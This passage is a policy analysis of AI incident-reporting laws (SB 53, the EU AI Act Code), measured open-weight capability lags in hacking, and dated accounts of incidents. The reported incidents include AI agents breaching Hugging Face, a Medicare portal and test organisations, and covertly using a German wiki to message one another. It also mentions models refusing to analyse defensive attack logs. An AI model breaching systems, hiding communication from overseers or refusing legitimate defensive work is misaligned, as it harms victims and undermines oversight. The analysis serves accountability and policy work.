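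SB 53's whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident more broadly, to include a theft of weights that causes only damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects but does not extend the developer's duty to report. An engineer who guards the weights might therefore be legally protected when warning the Attorney General of a catastrophic danger, even though the employer had no duty to report the theft.

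The EU Code's five-day limit for reporting a theft of weights applies even if nobody has been hurt. Samwald and colleagues define such theft to include unauthorised access to the weights as well as their transfer out of secure storage, and they treat a model taking its own weights the same way. If the developer in the example had signed the Code and noticed the theft on 2 March, its first report would be due by 7 March, the day before the weights appeared online. A signatory that wanted to delay might argue that the theft had not yet caused any of the harms listed in the AI Act. The AI Office could reply that losing the weights was serious harm to the developer's property.

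Arnold and Llerena want American laws to cover model theft even when it has caused no harm. Theft is probably the most serious omission from the state definitions for a comparison with open-weight models, because it removes the time defenders would otherwise have before those models catch up.

### Disclosures about new capabilities

The findings at the start of SB 53 describe incident reporting as a way for the government to respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, but the law's definition of a critical safety incident does not cover the emergence of such capabilities. LawAI notes that a company need not tell Cal OES even about a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. Employees responsible for managing such risks may report the danger and are protected from retaliation if they do, but they are not required to report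 it.

California requires information about capabilities through two other duties. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller companies, this can be a basic description of the model and its intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only one company, OpenAI, that publicly met the definition of a large frontier developer.

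A developer can meet this duty by publishing the report when it releases the model, which gives defenders no advance notice. Giving a model to outside testers does not count as deployment, so weeks of external testing can pass before anything becomes public. The developer may also redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, although it must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

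The other Californian duty applies before release. Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing. How early the summary arrives depends partly on when in the reporting schedule the developer makes the assessment. Suppose a developer sends one summary on 1 April and the next on 1 July, and releases a model on 15 June. If it had assessed its internal use of the model by the end of March, Cal OES would hear about it 75 days before release. If it made the assessment in mid-April, Cal OES might not hear until 16 days after release.

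The EU requires the earliest formal notice. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of knowing that the model will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that this duty can begin in the planning phase, because a company has to allocate computing power before a large training run. The Commission could therefore hear of a model months before its release.

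This notice is early because it contains little about what the model can do. The Act requires it when a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, but presumes this from the amount of computing used in training. A notification can therefore show that a very large model is coming without showing whether it can hack into a bank.

Each signatory of the Code must also adopt a safety framework that sorts systemic risks into tiers, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. A signatory must approve its framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and then has five business days to give the AI Office access, so the office should see a first framework at least a week before release. Of all these disclosures,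 this estimate comes closest to the forecast that would start Toner's adaptation buffer, although it goes to a regulator rather than to the people who need to prepare.

Signatories give the AI Office detailed evidence in a Model Report, due by the time they place a model on the market. The office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it has an interim report and considers the company to be acting in good faith. A full Model Report includes test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also compares the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when testers draw out its full abilities. The second assessment is especially useful for predicting what an equally capable open-weight model would allow, since users can remove that model's safeguards.

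Signatories must also describe how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions may differ in capability. A report on a model released in spring could therefore give the AI Office some warning of what to expect in autumn.

| Disclosure | What it covers | Who receives it | When it arrives relative to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | Basic facts about the model; for large frontier developers, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | The public | By the moment of release |
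| SB 53 internal-use summary | Catastrophic-risk assessments of internal use, from large frontier developers | Cal OES, confidentially | Usually every three months, so before or after release |
| AI Act Article 52 notification | Evidence that the model meets, or will meet, the condition for systemic risk | European Commission | Potentially months before |
| Code of Practice framework | Forecasts of when the developer will reach a higher risk tier | AI Office | For a first framework, at least about a week before |
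| Code of Practice Model Report | Test results, safeguards and plans for the next six months | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |

Disclosures made on or before release day leave the whole open-weight lag for preparation. In the earlier example with a 180-day lag, the developer reported the incident on day 105, but a transparency report would have been public on day 0. That report would have been weaker evidence, because a developer's own tests cannot show that real attackers have managed to use a capability. California also only requires the report to cover catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them, so a developer could lawfully leave out how much its model helps a human hacker.

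## How many months pass before open-weight models match a closed model?

Most recent measurements put the open-weight lag at between four and seven months. The figure depends on which abilities researchers test and how strictly they define a match. The measurements cover only closed models that open-weight models have already matched, so the wait for today's best closed model could be shorter or longer.

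### How to calculate a lag

The usual method is to take an open-weight model's score on a test, find the first closed model that reached that score, and count the days between the two release dates.

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.60 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. The first closed model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.45. The lag in this example is 153 days, or about five months.

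Kimi K2.6 scores almost two points less than Gemini 3 Pro. But Epoch's uncertainty ranges overlap, running from about 148 to 159 for Kimi and from about 151 to 161 for Gemini, so the two could be equally capable. A stricter comparison might require a closed model that Kimi outscored, such as GPT-5, which has 150.00 points. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, which makes the lag 256 days, or more than eight months.

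A security team that wants to know when criminals might first gain an ability should use the looser rule, because a model slightly worse than Gemini 3 Pro is nearly as useful to an attacker. But anyone who claims that open-weight models have caught up should have to show it under the stricter rule.

### The wait for today's best closed model

Subtracting release dates gives a closed model's lag only after an open-weight model has matched it. On 28 May 2026, the last day of Epoch's analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.35 points and no open-weight model was close. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro 35 days earlier, so its lag would be at least 35 days.

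A forecast has to extend a trend. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.5, came out on 27 January with 148.22 points, so the company gained 3.38 points in 83 days. At that rate, it would need another 190 days to gain the remaining 7.75 points and would match GPT-5.5 Pro in late October, about six months after that model's release. This forecast is weak because it relies on only two models from one company and assumes that the company keeps improving at the same rate.

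The backward-looking lag also leaves out gaps that are still open. Suppose open-weight models matched three closed models after four, five and six months, but have not matched a fourth after ten. The completed gaps average five months, even though the fourth gap has already lasted twice that. This underestimate is largest just after a closed developer makes an unusually big advance, when defenders most need a good estimate.

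The error can go the other way if open-weight developers speed up. An average over the past two years would then include slow catch-ups and could overstate how long the next one will take. When a developer reports an incident involving its newest model, defenders need to know how long open-weight models will take to match that model. The published figures measure past waits, so they are only indirect evidence about this one.

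### General capability: three to six months

The first of Epoch AI's two estimates, from October 2025, covered models released since January 2023. Epoch drew one line for the best closed score over time and another for the best open-weight score, then measured the time between the two lines at each score. The average gap was 3.5 months (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months), which was rounded down to three in the headline.

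Individual lags can be far from that average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, and Epoch counted it as caught up even though it scored one point lower. But Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B scored about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, so for several weeks in 2024 there was almost no gap.

For the second estimate, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the performance gap averaged eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

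"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The increase in the estimated lag from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind. Four months is well within the first estimate's margin of error. Epoch also calculated the averages differently, over levels of performance in the first estimate and over days in the second.

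The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, reached a figure closer to Epoch's stricter one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 just over six months earlier, on 11 December 2025. CAISI combined the test results using a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, so solving hard tasks counts for more than solving easy ones.

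These lags are for the strongest open-weight models. Models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card take longer to reach the same level. A 2025 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that these smaller models matched the performance of the best AI models within a year. An unskilled attacker with one gaming computer might therefore gain a given capability several months after a criminal group that can rent a cluster.

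### Public benchmarks probably make the lag look too short

When a benchmark's questions are public, developers can train a model to do well on it or accidentally include the questions in the training data. If open-weight developers do this more than closed-model developers, the lag on public benchmarks will be shorter than the lag on unfamiliar work.

CAISI found a much larger gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on a private coding test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%, a gap of about six points. The gap was 36 points on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test that requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, had placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found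 it significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

Familiarity with the questions may not explain all of that difference. PortBench tests another kind of programming, and a harder test produces larger gaps between strong models. On some of CAISI's mathematics tests, every model scores close to 100%, so the results barely separate them. GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 on one of these tests, 98.6% to 97.1%, but that is little evidence that it is better at mathematics.

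An informal comparison of 17 benchmarks, mostly using data that Epoch collects, is consistent with this. It put the lag at roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Some of the private benchmarks were only partly private, and a few of the evaluators ran open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose errors can lower a model's score. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It first checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results.

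Epoch also thinks its estimate may be too low, and gives the same reason about private benchmarks. It adds that closed developers do not always release their most capable models. Its index cannot include unreleased models, so the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one may be larger than the scores show. The extra gap helps defenders only if they learn about the unreleased model.

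Attackers work on real networks, which resemble unfamiliar tests more than published ones, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to when an open-weight model becomes as useful as a closed one for general work. Specialised tests measure hacking ability more directly.

### Hacking: four to seven months, on most tests

AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight normally require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt.

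GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. Both closed models were released on 5 February 2026, which puts the lag at 131 days. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model must attack from start to finish. AISI's main example, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was 204 days older, so AISI reports a lag of just under seven months.

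On the test range, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not the best closed model even then. Its lag must therefore be longer than AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months. That estimate describes GLM-5.2, so it is reasonable for a warning about the strongest open-weight model but not for a claim about open-weight models in general.

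AISI trusts its range results less than its short-task results because it has fewer ranges. A model that stalls at one step may lack the hacking skill for it, or may lose track of a long plan. The ranges have no staff trying to stop the attack, so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

The lag was longer through most of 2025. In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September were six to ten months behind. The drop since then is better evidence of a trend than the two Epoch estimates, because AISI kept the same 70 tasks so it could compare new models with earlier ones.

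CAISI's separate tests support the lower end of AISI's range. They included a set of difficult hacking puzzles and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which again implies a lag of a little over four months.

According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks and found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 5.7 months. Lyptus measured each model by the length of task it could complete, based on how long a human would need. That length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The lag equals one doubling time, so the best open-weight models could complete tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

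In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2 and the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, was six to seven months behind closed models. Epoch built the index earlier that year from about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them test whether a model can build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, so the index mostly covers one part of an attack.

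| Source | Abilities and models compared | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, models since January 2023 | 3.5 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
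| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | 291 hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these comparisons give each model the same number of attempts or tokens, but attackers can choose their own budget. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks more than three times as long when it had ten million tokens instead of two million. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could spend the savings on more attempts, which would shorten the lag in practice. AISI also thinks it slightly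 underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

### What makes the lag shorter or longer

Catching up is easier than leading, because a developer that follows knows the result is possible and often knows roughly how to reach it. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, and Epoch describes it as a rival to o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. OpenAI had kept its training method private, but DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained R1, which gave later developers a place to start.

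Another shortcut is distillation. A developer sends a closed model many requests, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer gets worked examples of a skill without having to discover how to produce them. Distillation requires access to the closed model, however, so a company that offers a model only to selected customers also keeps the model's outputs away from competitors.

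Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, may reproduce some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, was so far behind at building exploits. A plausible reason is that closed services block many requests for exploits, so a developer that relies on their answers would collect few good examples.

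Developers can also teach hacking directly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Hacking suits this training because software can check whether an attack worked. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, a Reuters story, GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 but was trained for longer and on more varied tasks. Z.ai did not have to repeat the most expensive stage of training, and announced GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2.

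Computing power limits open-weight developers less when they are catching up than it would if they tried to lead. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, less than a tenth of its estimate for GPT-5, which it calls speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only about two points lower. An advance that came mainly from a much larger training run would still probably take longer to copy than one that came from a better method.

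The lag also depends on whether companies keep publishing weights. Alibaba has released many open-weight Qwen models, but Epoch lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an online service. If Z.ai and Moonshot also withheld the weights of their best models, the lag would grow even if their research continued at the same speed. Briefly delaying a release has a smaller effect. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which is about a tenth of a five-month lag.

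### Biology has no measured lag

No one appears to have published an estimate of how many months open-weight models trail closed ones in abilities that would help someone make a biological weapon. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields.

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions to test its safeguards. GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A model that gave wrong instructions could therefore get the same score as one that gave dangerous ones.

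The closest available comparison is in general science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. This suggests that open-weight models have little left to gain in textbook knowledge. It does not show whether they are equally good at helping a novice troubleshoot failed laboratory work, which is much harder to test than answering multiple-choice questions.

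To measure the lag, researchers would have to run the same practical tests on several generations of closed and open-weight models, with safeguards off. Until someone publishes such results, health authorities have no good reason to assume that, after a closed model shows a dangerous biological ability, they will have four months, or seven, before open-weight models match it.

### Had anyone matched Claude Mythos Preview?

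Forecasts based on past lags are hard to apply to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and offered it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

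Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's hacking index. On that trend, closed models would have been expected to reach its level around November 2026. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027, 11 to 14 months after its release. AISI said its measured lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump.

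Claims that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model began within weeks of its release in June. A headline in SecureWorld's *Alert* said it had just matched Mythos at finding bugs. An attacker must also turn a bug into a working exploit, and CAISI's results show a wide gap at that step. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. It solved 39.3% of the hardest hacking puzzles, compared with 65.6% for Mythos Preview.

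Kimi K3 did better but still fell well short. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before Moonshot published the weights, and released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. As The Decoder reports, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench and did not achieve full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, whereas the leading American models did in 20.

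In the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. An attacker who could make ten attempts might need only one success, so the average understates the risk to a small, poorly defended company.

GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment, three points higher than in CAISI's assessment two weeks earlier. Small differences between scores from separate assessments are therefore weak evidence of a difference in capability. The 25-point gap between Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview is too large for this variation to explain.

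GLM-5.3 came much closer. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, within three points of CAISI's score for Mythos Preview. Z.ai put Mythos 5, a later and stronger Anthropic model, at 78.0% on the same test. On CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming flaws, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5.

Reuters noted that nobody had independently verified those results. Z.ai also reported a timed test in which GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. Reporting this test makes Z.ai's other scores a little more believable, because a company that wanted only to advertise parity would probably have left it out.

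*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights about two weeks after the announcement. If the ExploitBench score is right, an open-weight model had come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits between four and five months after Mythos Preview's release. The gap forecast from the old trend was more than twice as long.

In late September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models with Mythos Preview's abilities "have now arrived". They cited a CAISI assessment of 17 September that rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, but a model can be the best open-weight model without matching Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells a competing product and had argued for restricting Mythos Preview, so it has reasons to stress the danger of GLM-5.3. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, has commercial reasons to stress how good the model is.

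Epoch's October figure of six to seven months is hard to interpret because it could be counted back from two dates. Counting from GLM-5.3's release in late August gives late January to late February, when Opus 4.6 was among the best closed models. Counting from the article's publication on 16 October gives mid-March to mid-April, close to the announcement of Mythos Preview. If the release date is the right starting point, GLM-5.3 had not matched Mythos Preview across the whole index.

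Even then, it might have been only slightly behind. Mythos Preview was such a large advance that an open-weight model could be far better than every earlier closed model and still fall just short of it. A lag in months would be counted from one of those earlier models, so it would not show how small the remaining difference was.

Evidence published by the end of October 2026 shows that Kimi K3 had not matched Mythos Preview when the two institutes tested it. GLM-5.3 had probably come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but neither Z.ai's scores nor Epoch's lag estimate shows that it matched Mythos Preview at hacking overall.

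In a report of 29 October, Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could already turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release.

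## How long did real incidents take to be found and disclosed?

OpenAI took nine days to link its own agents to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and up to 54 days to find that another of its models had broken into an Australian government website in June. It told Hugging Face within about a day of finding out, but waited at least 29 days before telling the Australian government. These are the best-documented cases. Dates for other incidents are less complete, and for some it is unclear when the developer found out.

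The table separates the discovery delay from the disclosure delay, which is the time between the developer learning of an incident and telling the victim or an authority. Both are in days, and an incident that lasted more than one day is dated to its first day. A question mark means the date is approximate, inferred, or has little public evidence.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer learned | First notice to victim or authority | Public learned | Discovery delay | Disclosure delay |
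|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign GTG-1002 (Anthropic's model) | 2025, start unclear | Mid-September 2025 (?) | Within about 10 days (?) | 13 November 2025 | Unknown | Up to about 10 days (?) |
| Test incidents at three organisations (Anthropic) | From April 2026 (?) | Late July (?) | Unknown | 30 July | 82 to 120 days for the earliest (?) | At most 9 days (?) |
| German website (OpenAI) | May to June 2026 | Weeks before 4 September (?) | European Commission, by 8 September (?) | 4 September | Unknown | At least 2 weeks (?) |
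| Gemini test (Google) | May 2026 (?) | Unknown | Unknown | About 19 September (?) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June 2026, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 or 21 July (?) | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's role | 9 days | About 1 day (?) |

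### Hugging Face: the victim noticed first

Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. On 16 July, before it knew who the attacker was, Hugging Face published an account of the attack and said it had gone to the police.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what happened next, based on OpenAI's own technical report. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. The next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and on 21 July it said so publicly.

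In its statement that day, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the unusual activity internally. That may be true, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* calls it unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's own analysis. The nine-day delay therefore comes from a case where the victim was a technology company with a capable security team that published its findings within days. A victim that noticed nothing would have published nothing that could have alerted OpenAI.

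Hugging Face, the defender in this case, also needed an open-weight model to do its analysis. It first tried two of Anthropic's closed models, but they refused to process the logs because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

The nine-day figure also depends on the start date. Forlini dates the main part of the attack from 8 July, which would make the delay 12 days. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, between 50 and 80 days before it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. That activity preceded the July breach, so the full interval is not a delay in discovering it. But OpenAI might have prevented the breach, and it concedes in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

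Outside investigators did not settle what OpenAI should have understood in May. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation and agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew. Their study also left out May, since it covered 7 to 13 July according to Forlini, or 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local.

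### Medicare: eight weeks to find, four more to tell

The Australian case involved a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked an internal model to research government spending on medicines, and the model gained access to non-public parts of the site. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

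*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out the dates from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The breach happened at about 4 or 5 am on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so accounts give both dates. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the Australian date of the breach and 84 days after the American one.

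*OpenAI-Agent knackt Australiens Medicare-Portal* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports, from a press conference by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, that the agency's website had blocked the model's requests several times. But public websites routinely block requests, and the agency began to investigate a break-in only after it read the email from OpenAI, which had found the incident.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching records of earlier training and testing, which it began doing after the Hugging Face breach in July. On 28 July it said the search had found a small number of other cases in which models had used accounts on outside services, but nothing as serious as the Hugging Face attack. It found the Medicare breach within about two weeks of that statement. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) lists activity on three other Australian government sites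 that the same search identified in mid-August, although the material downloaded from one of them appears to have been public already.

The search understandably took weeks, since it covered billions of runs. The wait after 12 August is harder to excuse. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had been trying to work out a standard for its voluntary disclosures and should have talked to more people about how to do that well (The News International, *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*). He concluded that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

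The email supports his claim. It described in a few sentences what the model had been able to do, and offered a briefing and evidence. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability four days after reading the email. If OpenAI had sent the same email on 13 August, the agency could probably have confirmed it before the end of that week or early in the next.

The email then went unread for almost 36 hours because OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute both heard of the incident nine days after the email. Albanese told the public on 23 September, 96 days after the breach.

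### Incidents that came out months later

OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a 25-year-old German website about programming, to leave messages for one another. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits between May and June and that no one detected them until late August.

A moderator of the German wiki began removing the agents' pages in June, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, a summary of a Reuters investigation. The pages had therefore not gone entirely undetected, though the moderator may have taken them for the ordinary spam that any open wiki gets. In late August two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the pages while looking for signs of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. About half of the usernames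 appeared to refer to OpenAI. The researchers and Reuters published their findings on 4 September, between 96 and 126 days after the activity began.

ETV Bharat's *Rogue OpenAI Agents Turn German Website Into Message Board For Other Bots* (2026), also drawing on Reuters, reports that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier, while executives were dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach, and had not made it public. Reuters' sources said that some employees, including legal advisers, had opposed a wider investigation. OpenAI said the claim about its lawyers was false, and it disputed an outside expert's description of the activity as attempted hacking. A company that does not see an event as an attack may sincerely conclude that it has nothing to disclose, which is one reason voluntary disclosure is a poor guide to how often such incidents happen.

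The European Commission had received a report from OpenAI by 8 September, according to LB.ua's *Агенти OpenAI захопили німецький вікіфорум і тижнями приховували цей інцидент* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Euronews coverage. It is unclear whether the report arrived before the story broke. If it arrived afterwards, the Commission learned of the incident from the press.

Anthropic's incidents also came to light after the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, an AFP story, reports that Anthropic discovered its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April and the disclosure to 30 July. We can only infer when Anthropic learned of the incidents. It reviewed hundreds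 of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack, and if that review uncovered them, it did so between 21 and 30 July. In that case, the earliest would have gone unnoticed for roughly 12 to 17 weeks, and Anthropic would have disclosed the incidents within nine days of finding them.

According to the same AFP story, Google's Gemini broke into several systems, reportedly during a test in May, and this was confirmed only around 19 September. If both dates are right, the public learned of it 111 to 141 days later, but the dates don't show how long Google took to find out.

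The GTG-1002 campaign was a different sort of incident because it was deliberate. GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group that used its Claude model to spy on other organisations, and which Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. In its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic said it had detected the activity in mid-September. Over about ten days, it investigated the extent of the campaign, banned accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It disclosed the campaign publicly about two months after detecting it. Anthropic could catch the group only because the spies were using its service and not an open-weight model on their own computers.

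### A reporting deadline does not make anyone look sooner

The following dates assume that the laws' reporting windows applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, without settling whether any of the laws covered it. A 15-day window would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. A 72-hour window would have required one by 15 August, 26 days before the email. Either would have helped, but neither would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, when no deadline was running. Even with the 72-hour window, the Australian government could have waited 57 days for a report that was on time.

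The reporting windows would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI published its role in the attack a day after finding the evidence, within even a 72-hour window. If the window began at a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, instead of at discovery, it might have started a day earlier, with the alert of 19 July. An even earlier start would require arguing that the signals in May or early July should already have alarmed the company, and those signals came before the main attack.

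The further back a company searches, the older an incident can be and still be reported on time. OpenAI told the Australian hearing that it was reviewing tests from as early as November 2025. If the review had found a reportable incident from 30 November 2025 on the day of the hearing, the incident would have been 310 days old, and a report to California on 21 October would still have met the 15-day deadline.

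A deadline of this kind can discourage companies from reviewing old records, because they only have to report what they discover. A review can create new obligations and cause considerable embarrassment, as OpenAI found in Australia. Companies have other reasons to search, such as the fear that a victim or journalist will expose them and the wish to fix a dangerous model, but the deadline doesn't create those reasons.

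Signatories to the EU Code of Practice are asked to look for incidents, partly by following news reports and research. Following these sources helps only if someone outside the company has noticed the incident and written about it. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, and OpenAI had read about the attack by 17 July, though it initially thought it might be a victim. Nothing was published about the Medicare breach until the Australian government announced it, six weeks after OpenAI learned of it.

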